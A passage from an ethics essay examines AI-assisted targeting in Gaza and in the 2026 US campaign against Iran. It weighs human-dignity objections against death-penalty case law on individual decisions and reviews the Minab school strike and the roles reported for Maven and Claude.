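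Two of the army's reported judgements about junior militants are also hard to reconcile. According to the Lavender officers, the army would not spend time verifying a target of that rank, yet it would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill him. If killing him was important enough to justify those deaths, it was important enough to spend an hour confirming who he was. A commander could answer that analysts were scarce and were needed to find rocket crews. But he would then be saving analysts' time by putting the neighbours at risk. Whatever he feels about the neighbours, that choice expresses a low opinion of the worth of their lives, and it would do so even if he had set the casualty limits without software.

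Computers therefore mainly add scale. No staff of clerks could keep scores on 2.3 million people up to date, or find enough targets for a campaign that attacks more than 400 a day. If Sparrow is right that most people find it disrespectful to send a robot to kill someone, letting software choose which house to attack may also be somewhat disrespectful, although he was discussing machines that carry out the attack.

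### Renic and Schwarz on systematic killing

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, the political theorists Renic and Schwarz (2023) collect historical examples of systematic killing, most of them without AI. In the Second Boer War, the British drove guerrillas across the country like game and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, the Pentagon under Robert McNamara counted enemy bodies, and the medic Wayne Smith remembered "a real incentivizing of death". Renic and Schwarz also discuss the Nazi camps, but say they are not equating autonomous weapons with genocide. They accept that every army needs systems, but object when calculation, classification and optimisation come to dominate the killing.

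They argue that this degrades the victims first. A system sorts people into fixed categories and suppresses the differences between them, including those that would show someone is not a proper target. In Vietnam, where black pajamas could be enough to make a peasant a suspect, the pressure for a high body count gave American troops little reason to look more closely.

It also degrades those who kill. Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three processes that weaken inhibitions against violence. Through authorisation, people leave the moral decision to a superior, who may leave it to someone higher. Routinisation breaks the work into small tasks, so people have fewer occasions to ask whether it is right. Dehumanisation removes the victims from the group to whom moral rules apply. Renic and Schwarz think software can take the superior's place in authorisation,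 because operators who don't understand how it reached its answer tend to defer to it.

*Crimes of Dispassion* is about autonomous weapons, but in *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, a short essay from the month when the revelations about the Gospel spread, Renic and Schwarz extend the argument to a system in which people approve the targets. They find little comfort in the presence of humans and want humanity, by which they mean decency, restraint and a refusal to stretch the category of people one may kill. They also doubt that faster software will be used to refine targeting, because they think its purpose is to expand targeting. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) uses the same argument to warn of moral deskilling, the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice.

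The claim about those who kill is partly causal, and the evidence for it is weaker than its confident tone suggests. Historical atrocities show that systems and cruelty can go together, but these cases were chosen because they went badly. Systems can also enforce restraint, as Renic and Schwarz admit when they mention the rules of war. For example, a checklist can include whether the family has left the building. Several Israeli officers later told a journalist what they thought was wrong with their work, so they had not lost the ability to judge it, although this did not stop them from doing it.

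The claim about the victims depends less on psychology, because it concerns how the system classifies them. When an officer adds a family's home to the target bank to raise a unit's output, the family has a complaint even if he remains kind and thoughtful.

### Whose understanding counts?

Israelis and Palestinians disagree about what the bombing means. The Israeli military presents the Gospel as a tool for precise attacks. +972 Magazine reports that Palestinians see the mass displacement that accompanied the bombing as a new Nakba, their name for the expulsions and flight of 1948. Anderson and Pildes can reply that some interpretations fit the facts better than others. But their theory relies on a community with shared practices and, in the legal cases, on courts that can rule on the question, and two peoples at war have very little of either.

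One can partly avoid the problem by comparing the army with its own past. In 2002 Israel bombed the home of Salah Shehade, the head of Hamas's military wing. By +972 Magazine's count, the one-ton bomb also killed his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians, and it caused an uproar in Israel and abroad. With that in mind, the army used a much smaller bomb in 2003 on a meeting of senior Hamas leaders, who escaped. Twenty years later, it reportedly accepted about as many civilian deaths to kill one junior militant as the Shehade bombing had caused.

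A defender of the army could argue that it raised its limits because it now sees the danger as greater, and that it values Palestinian lives as much as before. One of the men who escaped in 2003 was Mohammed Deif, whom Israel regards as a planner of the 7 October attack. The argument is believable for men like Deif, but much less believable for the Hamas members who, in the words of one security official, "don't really matter for anything" and whose houses the army could now bomb too.

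### What the meaning adds to the deaths

An insult matters less to people than losing their families in an air strike, and one might doubt that the strike's meaning matters at all. The legal scholar Matthew Adler, who has criticised expressive theories at length, denies that an act's linguistic meaning is fundamentally relevant to whether it is right or wrong. He and his opponents, Anderson and Pildes, agree that they were partly arguing about different things, because Anderson and Pildes are concerned with the reasons for an action more than with any message it carries.

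Their best example of a wrong without a further injury is a case about Richmond, Virginia. The city annexed surrounding land, which reduced the black share of its population from 52 to 42 percent. It then replaced citywide council elections with elections by ward, so that black voters kept a fair share of power. In 1975 the US Supreme Court accepted that the result was lawful, but held that the annexation would still be invalid if the city's purpose had been to discriminate. *Is Discrimination Harmful?* argues that if discrimination is wrong only because it makes people worse off, it is hard to say what is wrong with discrimination that kills them. This is because philosophers disagree about whether a dead person can be worse off. Accounts based on meaning avoid this puzzle. The argument is ingenious, but it will not persuade anyone who thines that death obviously harms the person who dies.

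In Gaza, the expressive complaint is most useful for explaining how the system may have wronged people the army never attacked. A resident with a low score whose building is still standing has suffered no injury from the score, so if the system wronged him, something like Hellman's account is needed to explain how. On that account, those who died suffered a further wrong, but a small one compared with the loss of their lives.

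### If speed spared civilians

When the military announced its use of the Gospel, a senior intelligence official said it allowed strikes with "minimal damage to non-combatants". An expressive theory must account for this claim, because Anderson and Pildes insist that we show respect for people largely by pursuing consequences that are good for them. An army that slowed down to look respectful, and killed more bystanders as a result, would not be respecting anyone. If officers used fast software to find the hour when a family was out, their speed would express care.

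But fewer deaths in each strike can still mean more deaths overall. Suppose a slow process supports 100 strikes that kill three civilians each, and a fast one supports 1,000 strikes that kill one each. The fast process kills 1,000 civilians instead of 300. Whether it spared anyone depends on how many of the extra strikes the army would have made anyway, using methods that killed more civilians.

The figures from Gaza cannot settle this. By 11 November 2023, according to UN data, Israel had killed 11,078 Palestinians, including fighters, or about three for every four targets it had attacked. Nobody knows how many people a slower campaign would have killed, and one that relied more on artillery might have killed more people per target.

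The evidence is better on what the army did with the time it saved. A source who had worked on attacks on high-rises said that emptying one takes two to three hours, during which the army phones the residents, fires warning missiles and checks by drone that people are leaving. In the 2023 war, the air force's chief of staff said that it no longer fired warning shots at roofs "where there is an enemy". The military still phoned residents when, in its words, circumstances allowed. But +972 Magazine found at least two residential high-rises that the air force had brought down without warning, one with about 120 people inside, according to residents.

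## Death-penalty cases and the Israeli targeted-killing judgment: deciding about one person

Courts have worked out in much more detail what a state must consider before it executes someone than before it kills someone in war. Judges in several countries have ruled that a law may not make death the automatic sentence for a crime, because somebody has to decide about each offender. People make a similar demand when they ask whether an air strike was based on grounds specific to the person targeted. The death-penalty rulings don't bind an army at war, but they show what an individual decision involves, and some of that could apply to a suspected fighter.

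### A lookout in North Carolina

James Woodson had been drinking heavily the day he and three other men robbed a shop in June 1974. The prosecution's evidence showed that one of them, Luby Waxton, had hit him in the face and threatened to kill him, to sober him up and make him come along. Woodson waited in the car with a rifle while two of the others went inside, and one of them shot the cashier dead. Leonard Tucker, who had handed Woodson the rifle and gone into the shop, pleaded guilty to lesser offences and got 20 to 30 years. Woodson said he had acted under threat and would not consider a plea. The jury convicted him of first-degree murder, which carried an automatic death sentence under North Carolina law.

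In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to overturn a mandatory death sentence. Two of them thought the death penalty was always unconstitutional. The other three accepted it in principle but objected to making it mandatory. They pointed out that American juries had often refused to convict plainly guilty people under mandatory death-penalty laws, and that the states had given those laws up over more than a century. They also thought North Carolina's new law only hid the problem of arbitrary sentences, since some juries would still acquit a murderer to save him from execution and others would not.

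Their remaining reason was respect for the offender. A process that ignores his character, his record and the circumstances of his crime leaves no room for compassion, they wrote, and treats offenders "as members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass". They regarded individual sentencing as good policy for lesser punishments, but thought the Constitution required it for death because death is final, so it is more important to be sure the sentence is right. The ruling saved the lives of Woodson and 120 other prisoners, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Subject of Famous Supreme Court Decision Has Made a New Life*.

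William Rehnquist, who dissented, objected that the Court would now spare a murderer in North Carolina and let Florida execute an identical one convicted on the same evidence. Individual decisions do produce unequal results, but so did the mandatory law, because it left the choice to juries that were willing to ignore it. Fixed rules in targeting can also move a choice without removing it, as when officers lowered Lavender's threshold on days without enough targets.

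### A judge with no alternative

Sandra Lockett drove the getaway car for a robbery in Ohio in which an accomplice killed a pawnbroker. Under Ohio law, a judge could spare a convicted murderer for only three reasons: the victim had helped bring about the crime, the offender had acted under duress or strong provocation, or the crime was mainly the product of psychosis or mental deficiency. Lockett was 21 and had played a minor part, but neither fact was among those reasons. The judge said he had no alternative but to sentence her to death, whether he liked the law or not.

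The Supreme Court overturned her sentence in *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that whoever passes sentence must be free to consider anything about the defendant's character, record or crime that she offers as a reason to let her live. The Court had already required individual consideration in *Woodson*. After *Lockett*, a legislature also could not decide in advance which facts about a person could count in her favour.

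Lockett's case bears on human approval because a human judge sentenced her. He had sat through her trial, knew her age and her role, and had all the time he needed, but the law prevented him from acting on what he knew. An officer who must approve every file that meets a set of criteria is in the same position, and more time or a fuller file would not help him.

Courts outside the United States have reasoned similarly. In *Mithu v. Punjab* (1983), the Supreme Court of India struck down a law that required death for anyone who committed murder while serving a life sentence. It did so even though such laws are the best case for a mandatory penalty, because they apply to a small class defined partly by the offender's record. The US Supreme Court had expressly left open in *Woodson* whether such laws were constitutional. One of the Indian judges, O. Chinnappa Reddy, objected to any law that imposes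 death without the "involvement of the judicial mind", which is close to Heyns's view that nobody has the authority to kill without applying their mind. In 1987, the US Supreme Court also struck down a Nevada law of this kind.

*Reyes v. The Queen* (2002) came from Belize, where murder by shooting carried an automatic death sentence. The Privy Council, a court in London that heard final appeals from Belize, ruled the automatic sentence unconstitutional. Lord Bingham wrote that an offender who has no chance to persuade a court that death would be excessive is treated "as no human being should be treated". The government's power to grant mercy afterwards did not make the sentence constitutional, because mercy from officials is not a judicial decision about the right sentence. By the same reasoning, a pilot's freedom to hold fire would not make up for an army's failure to examine the evidence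 against the man targeted.

### Scores that decide and scores that inform

Judges have also had to decide how far they may rely on a number. American states may not execute people with intellectual disabilities, and Florida refused to hear further evidence of disability from prisoners who scored above 70 on IQ tests. Freddie Lee Hall had seven valid scores between 71 and 80. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the US Supreme Court faulted Florida for treating the score as final, although experts also consider school records, medical history and how the person copes with daily life. The Court also faulted the state for ignoring the test's margin of error. A man who scores 72 may have a true IQ between about 69 and 75, so his score can't show which side of 70 he is on.

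The Court added that several similar scores do not settle the matter either, because the same flaw may have affected every test. Likewise, an analyst who checks a target by running his phone records through the software again, and gets the same score, has learned nothing about whether the target was the person carrying the phone.

In *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to consider how judges may weigh several IQ scores together. Alabama wanted to execute Joseph Smith, whose five scores ranged from 72 to 78. A federal judge had called his a "close case", looked at his schooling and everyday abilities, and found him intellectually disabled. On 21 May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the case as "improvidently granted", meaning that it should not have taken it. The dismissal, by five votes to four, left the decision in Smith's favour in place without ruling on the merits (Dwyer,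 2026, *Supreme Court narrowly spares 'intellectually disabled' murderer from execution*). The question about multiple scores is still open, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* notes, and *Hall* remains the leading authority on rigid cut-offs.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted in a concurrence that even Alabama and the federal government accepted that no single formula was correct. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that without clearer guidance these cases would become battles of experts, in which a man's life depends on which expert the judge believes. He had a point, but if there were a formula, the experts would argue about that instead.

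*Hall* allows some cut-offs. A prisoner whose scores are all far above 70 can't demand the same inquiry as Smith, so an army might argue that the highest scores on its list need no further check either. But a margin of error covers only some kinds of mistake. An IQ test measures the person who takes it, while a targeting score can be based on someone else's data. If a Hamas member has given his phone to his brother, the brother may get a very high score because of the Hamas member's activity.

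In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge had consulted a risk score alongside other evidence when sentencing Eric Loomis. Police had arrested Loomis over a drive-by shooting, which he denied, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker kept its method secret, rated him a high risk for reoffending, and the judge mentioned this when he sent Loomis to prison. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Judges must also receive a written warning that the scores draw on group data and so identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual.

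This rule seems sensible for targeting too, since a killing would seem to call for at least as much care as a prison sentence. But it's easy to satisfy on paper. Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and nobody could check this. Holbrook's drone experiment gives reason to doubt such claims, because people in it deferred even to random advice. A stricter rule would require the approver to record his own view of the evidence before seeing the score. By the officers' account, Lavender's reviewers could not have done this for junior targets, because their only evidence apart from the score was a voice.

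### What a pattern cannot prove

People who suspect that a state is not deciding case by case often have only statistics as evidence. Warren McCleskey, a black man, was on death row in Georgia for killing a white police officer. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases by the legal scholar David Baldus and his colleagues. After allowing for 39 non-racial factors, they found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high if the victim was white. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court assumed that the study was sound and upheld the sentence by five votes to four. The Court held that McCleskey had to prove that somebody in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose, which a pattern across many cases did not do. Lewis Powell, who wrote the majority opinion, later told his biographer that he would change his vote.

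A family in Gaza would face the same difficulty with Lavender's reported error rate. If one in ten marked men was marked by mistake, that doesn't show that their relative was marked by mistake, or that nobody examined the evidence against him. The army holds the records that could show either.

*McCleskey* also raises a problem for the army. If a pattern across 2,000 cases can't establish what happened in one of them, a 90 percent success rate across a sample can't establish that a particular man is a militant. The comparison is loose, because the Court was looking for an official's motive, while a commander may act on probabilities. Still, an army would need to explain why statistics about a group are enough to justify killing one of its members but not enough to challenge that decision. Figures such as rejection rates remain the best evidence about whether the review process works, but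 a family can't learn from them how their relative got onto the list.

### From the murderer to the fighter

The analogy between execution and targeting can be put as an argument:

1. Respect for human dignity requires a state to consider a convicted murderer individually before it kills him.
2. It requires this because he is a human being and death is final, not because the killing is a punishment.
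3. A suspected fighter is a human being too, and his death is just as final.
4. Respect for human dignity therefore requires a state to give a suspected fighter some individual consideration before it kills him.

Most of the disagreement will be about the second step. The opinion in *Woodson* partly supports it, because the justices required individual consideration only when the penalty was death and based that requirement on "fundamental respect for humanity". But the facts they wanted the court to consider, such as a man's character and past, mostly bear on what he deserves, and nobody thinks a rifleman should look into an enemy soldier's past before firing.

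The argument is stronger if we separate a court's decision about whether a defendant committed murder from its decision about whether he should die for it. North Carolina's law eliminated only the second decision. Woodson had a trial, with evidence about what he in particular had done and lawyers who could dispute it, and the justices still found the process inadequate.

The law of war resembles the mandatory death-penalty law that the US Supreme Court struck down in Woodson v. North Carolina. Once a man is known to be a fighter, his enemies may generally kill him whatever his character or record. But somebody still has to establish that he is a fighter, just as a jury had to establish that Woodson had taken part in the robbery. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, nobody did this for many suspected junior militants. The analogy therefore strongly supports requiring an individual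 finding that a man is a fighter, but gives much weaker support to requiring an individual judgement about whether he deserves to live.

### Four differences

Executions and air strikes differ greatly, and a defender of the army can argue that the death-penalty cases are therefore irrelevant. But the differences are larger for some targets than for others.

| | Convicted murderer | Named suspect at home | Soldier in battle |
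|---|---|---|---|
| Why the state kills him | To punish a past crime | To prevent future attacks | To defeat the force he belongs to |
| Is he in the state's power? | Yes | Usually not, but troops can sometimes arrest him | No |
| What shows that he may be killed | A verdict on evidence he could contest | Intelligence he has never seen | His uniform, his weapon and where he is |
| Time for the decision | Years | Often hours or days | Sometimes seconds |

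Remorse matters in court because punishment is for what someone did, but it hardly matters on a battlefield, where the purpose of defence is to prevent what he will do. An army still has to find out who he is, because killing him defends nobody if he poses no threat.

Custody makes a bigger difference, because Smith could stay in his cell, where he was no danger to Alabama's public, while the courts argued for more than twenty years about whether he was intellectually disabled. A militant at large may fire a rocket tomorrow. The people it would kill have dignity too, so the army can't give him the benefit of every doubt when doing so endangers them. How much doubt the army should accept depends on how dangerous he is and how soon he might act. A low-ranking member who is asleep is unlikely to pose a danger so urgent that the army can't spend an hour checking first.

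Guilt and status differ most clearly for a soldier in uniform, because no one needs to weigh evidence to establish that he is a soldier. When the army claims that the suspect at home is a fighter, it is making an allegation about his conduct and associations, so in this respect he is more like a defendant than a soldier.

The time available for a decision also varies. A soldier who waits for proof may die, but an army that can wait for a man to go home before striking him can't claim it had no time to read his file.

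So the analogy holds much better for a named man at home than for a soldier in battle. It applies most strongly when the case against someone depends on inference and nobody is in immediate danger, which is also when software that searches for hidden members of an armed group is most useful. Having a name or being at home does not itself make the difference. A uniformed general asleep at home is still plainly a general, and a drone crew that sees an unnamed man planting a bomb has direct evidence against him.

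### The Israeli judgment of 2006

The Israeli Supreme Court examined this middle case in its December 2006 ruling on a petition by the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel against the government's policy of killing suspected terrorists in the occupied territories. Aharon Barak, who had just retired as the court's president, wrote the main opinion. He held that the lawfulness of each killing depends on its own facts, and he neither banned nor approved the policy as a whole. He wrote that unlawful combatants are not outlaws and that "their human dignity as well is to be honored".

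Barak classified members of armed groups as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Driving fighters to an attack or planning one counts as direct participation, but selling them food or medicine does not. A person who takes part once and then leaves regains his protection, while someone who has made the armed group his "home" and only rests between attacks remains a target.

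The judgment set conditions for killing such a person, in addition to the usual limit on harm to bystanders:

- **Evidence.** The army must have thoroughly verified information about who he is and what he has done. It bears a heavy burden of proof, and if in doubt, it must check carefully before it attacks.
- **Less harmful means.** The army may not kill him if it can arrest, question and try him instead without too much risk to its soldiers.
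- **Review.** After an attack, an independent investigation must examine whether the army identified the right person and what happened. In suitable cases, the state should compensate innocent civilians.

These conditions adapt parts of a criminal case to what an army can do. Verifying the evidence takes the place of the trial. The duty to consider arrest partly takes the place of sentencing, because someone must ask whether this person has to die. Barak based that duty on proportionality in Israeli domestic law, so it doesn't depend on whether Goodman or Schmitt is right about a general duty to capture.

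The investigation is the weakest substitute, because an appeal can save a prisoner but an inquiry into a strike comes too late for the man the strike killed. An inquiry may also take years. Israel eventually set up a commission on the 2002 bombing that killed Salah Shehade and his neighbours. It reported in 2011, more than eight years after the attack, and blamed faulty intelligence about the civilians nearby, but found no crime. Reviews can still protect later targets if officers expect to be asked what they knew. But according to the officers who spoke to Abraham, the army had stopped checking who died in strikes on junior targets, so an investigator would have had little evidence.

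Barak was writing about an occupying army that struck a limited number of suspects and could often send troops to arrest them. Israel could seldom have arrested a man in Gaza City in the autumn of 2023, so the duty to consider arrest would rarely have saved anyone there. The army can also argue that Barak's conditions protect civilians and that members of Hamas's military wing are not civilians. But that argument assumes that the man is a member, which the evidence has to show. Of Barak's conditions, the duty to verify transfers most easily to a larger war, because it does not depend on who controls the territory. The military and the Lavender officers disagree about whether analysts verified junior targets in Gaza.

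### Enemies as individuals

Samuel Issacharoff and Pildes, both law professors at New York University, think that states are moving towards individual judgements about their enemies. They see the change in some court rulings, including the Israeli judgment, but think it has come more from gradual changes in practice than from settled law. In traditional wars, a soldier could be killed because he belonged to the enemy's forces, whether he had fired a shot or only handled paperwork. Membership also governed his captivity, since prisoners of war went home together when the fighting ended. With terrorist groups, they write, "the act defines the status", because these groups often have no formal way of joining and a state usually has to infer that someone is a member from what he has done.

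To describe the change, they distinguish two kinds of fact. Whether someone is a soldier in the opposing army is what they call a legislative fact, because it places him in a category. Whether he is the person who did a particular thing is an adjudicative fact, the sort a court decides. An army that kills people for their actions needs adjudicative facts, and they expected armies to create internal procedures like a court's for establishing them.

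Issacharoff and Pildes draw their evidence largely from the Obama administration. John Brennan, then the president's counterterrorism adviser, said that the United States did not try to kill every member of al-Qaeda, only those who posed a significant threat, such as operational leaders and people preparing attacks. Attorney General Eric Holder set narrower conditions for American citizens abroad, including that the person held a senior operational role and could not feasibly be captured. The *New York Times* reported that officials sometimes needed five or six meetings to approve a name. Issacharoff and Pildes could not tell whether the administration thought the law required this approach or saw it as a matter of morality and good strategy.

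Speeches about named leaders describe only part of what the United States was doing. Its officials spent five meetings on one name, but by Heller's account most American drone attacks were signature strikes, aimed at men the government could not identify. This suggests that states make careful individual judgements about the few people they consider important and rely on profiles for the rest, though it doesn't refute the idea that modern war calls for individual judgements.

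Issacharoff and Pildes also expected better technology to strengthen the trend. An army that can aim more precisely comes under pressure to do so, and they thought a legal duty might follow. But according to the officers' accounts from Gaza, their army used Lavender to pick out far more individuals than before while knowing less about each of them.

Judging enemies one at a time creates a political problem, because the more a killing depends on what a particular man did, the more it looks like a criminal sentence, and the more people will ask why soldiers are passing it instead of judges. Issacharoff and Pildes answer that the state often cannot arrest the man without unacceptable risks, and that critics of targeted killing need to offer a realistic alternative. This explains why there can be no trial, but not why the evidence should get less scrutiny, and they themselves call for procedures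 that would provide more.

American law treats captives and targets differently in this respect. In 2004 the US Supreme Court ruled that Yaser Hamdi, a citizen whom the military held as an enemy combatant, could challenge the factual basis for his detention. But Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2010 that a state at war need not give its targets any legal process before it uses lethal force. A man whom the army has mistaken for a fighter may therefore get a hearing only if it captures him. Custody explains much of the difference, because a prisoner can wait for a hearing and speak at it. A target is absent, so any fact in his favour has to come from the people deciding whether to kill him.

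## Iran, 2026: the claim that humans make the decisions

The number of targets people have to get through affects whether they look for facts in a target's favour before deciding on a strike. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Lyngaas writes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the US military has used AI more in this war than in any before it.

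American officials have answered critics with the common reply to the dignity objection. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee, adding that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a statement broadcast by Democracy Now! that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also praised AI tools for cutting work that took hours, and sometimes days, to seconds.

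Nobody has produced evidence that software launched a missile by itself in Iran, so both men are probably right that humans gave the final orders. How much a person decided by giving an order depends on what the software had already done and how much time the person had.

### Maven and Claude

The main targeting software in the campaign is the Maven Smart System, made by the American data company Palantir. Early Maven labelled objects in drone video, but the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) describes a program that combines more than 150 streams of data and handles everything from targeting to command. Albergotti (2026) writes in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that users plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping. Maven can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and work out the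 fuel and munitions for an attack. In a Palantir video, the Pentagon's chief AI officer showed how a potential target moves into a "workflow" for commanders to consider. He said the military used to need eight or nine separate systems for this.

Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ran inside Maven during the campaign, but reports differ on what it did. Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents. Lyngaas's sources say it sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. Military Times reports that it ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

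A summary mostly saves an officer reading time. A drafted justification comes much closer to replacing the considered judgement that Asaro wants from a human, because working out why an attack is lawful is a large part of judging it. An officer could still read the draft critically and reject it, but if he only signs it, he hasn't worked out the reasons on file himself. The military has not published these drafts, so outsiders can't tell how often its lawyers changed them.

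### A thousand targets in a day

A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff could spend longer than that on each target because many people work at once, and they had chosen some of the targets long before the war. But a faster pace still leaves less time for each file unless the number of reviewers grows with it. Suppose 50 people each spend eight hours reviewing targets, or 400 hours in total. That allows four hours per file for 100 targets, but only 24 minutes per file for 1,000. If an analyst, an imagery specialist, a lawyer and a commander must all review each file, those 24 minutes give each of them six minutes.

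These figures are invented, but officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry described the same pressure to the Los Angeles Times. They said the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack had left less time to finalise targets. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and check them against the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this in several minutes with Maven.

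Faster sifting would give officers more time to think if the number of targets stayed the same. But Cooper's predecessor, the retired general Michael Kurilla, described the gain in terms of volume, saying Central Command had built a system that could attack more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, "with the capacity to do even more". By his account, the difficulty of finding targets had limited the pace of operations in Afghanistan. Once software makes targets easy to find, human review is more likely to be what limits the pace, so commanders in a hurry have a reason to shorten the review.

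Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon units responsible for reducing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The Biden administration had built up this work after the 2021 Kabul strike.

Witnesses warned members of Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and two policy institutes, along with Joe Chapa, a researcher in applied ethics.

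A 2023 Pentagon directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He gave mine-hunting and missile defence as examples of where he wanted more autonomy, so an update may not require anyone to spend longer on each target.

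### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026). In the first weeks, an Iranian-American journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* objected that every figure came from the Iranian government. The exact number is uncertain, but American officials involved in the inquiry do not dispute that the strike killed a very large number of children.

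The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Amnesty International analysed satellite images and found that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. The school had its own website and online maps labelled it as a school, but the American targeting database still listed it as a military site.

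One American analyst had noticed the changes by 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. Craig Jones, a geographer who studies how armies choose targets, told Democracy Now! that half an hour of drone footage that morning would have shown parents dropping off their daughters. According to early reports, about 40 minutes passed between the two strikes. If that is right, someone could have looked again before the second strike, but it isn't clear whether anyone was watching.

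Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said in March that humans, not AI, were to blame. On their account, the compound was probably on a list people had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two, but without comparing new images with old ones, they had little reason to doubt that it was military. If they had seen something odd, they could have asked for computer vision software to compare the images.

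Later accounts made the failure look less innocent. Cohen's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

In September, officials involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that some of Central Command's staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Albergotti's sources had not made this criticism. Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software.

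These accounts are compatible. People put the wrong information in the database, and other people trusted software to catch mistakes that its maker says it was not meant to catch. This is another case of automation bias, this time an error of omission.

### An inquiry without a published result

The Pentagon has not published an official explanation. In March, news organisations reported a preliminary finding that the strike was a "targeting mistake" based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, as summarised in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*. A general from outside Central Command led the full inquiry and, according to members of Congress, submitted an initial report in April. Pentagon officials later planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report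 on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The causes were still not public on 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item that summarises an article in The Atlantic.

A United Nations fact-finding mission publicly concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, because the United States had failed to "do everything feasible to verify" the target. The mission said this failure "went beyond negligence". This conclusion concerns the people who planned and approved the attack, and does not depend on whether their software worked.

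### Why Minab does not prove an AI error

The decisive error at Minab, the classification of a school as a military site, was already years old when the war began. An army planning the attack with paper folders could have made the same mistake from the same record. Critics still quickly cited Minab as an example of what happens when an army lets AI choose targets. Briseño (2026) reports in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* that Democratic lawmakers were still asking in September whether the Pentagon's rush to adopt AI had led to faulty operations.

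The critics would need to know what Maven did with that record to show that AI made an error of its own. The officials say that staff fed the site into Maven with other potential targets and that the site "emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets". They do not say whether software or a person moved it up the list, and Claude may never have processed the file. If software did rank the site highly, the ranking may have been reasonable, because a Revolutionary Guard naval base would have been an obvious target if it had still been there.

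AI may still have contributed to the mistake at Minab. The military bombed the school even though it had Maven and Claude. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search would have found the school, and explains the failure by saying that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, not to recheck fixed ones. If so, the software could have done the check, but nobody had assigned it. The inquiry's criticism of over-reliance also suggests that having the software made some people less careful, although the public accounts do not show whether any of those people handled this file.

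The Minab strike is consistent with Hegseth's claim that humans make the decisions, but that gives little comfort. A commander must have approved the strike, presumably with the authority to refuse it. If Cohen's sources are right, senior commanders had even weighed the use of old intelligence beforehand and accepted it for the sake of speed. But that decision covered a whole set of targets. Nobody seems to have weighed whether to bomb a school, because nobody who approved the strike appears to have known that the target was a school.

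### Buildings and people

The missiles at Minab were aimed at a building. An attacker has to establish what people use a building for before selecting it, but selecting a man requires establishing who he is or what he is doing. This difference affects which of the five questions can support a dignity objection.

| Question | Attack on a building or other object | Attack on a selected person |
|---|---|---|
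| Did a human weigh the decision? | Yes, if people may die there | Yes |
| Was the target addressed as a person? | Only loosely, since the attacker has selected a place | Yes |
| Were the grounds individual? | No, they concern the use of the place | Yes |
| Could someone refrain? | Yes, if people may die there | Yes |
| What does the practice express? | Yes, through the rules for checking and for accepting civilian deaths | Yes, through the way the army selects people as well |

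"Yes" here means only that the question can support a dignity complaint. None of the questions supports one when the target is an unmanned radar, so an army could let software nominate a thousand such radars without violating anyone's dignity. The number of targets in Iran therefore doesn't by itself show that the campaign violated anyone's dignity.

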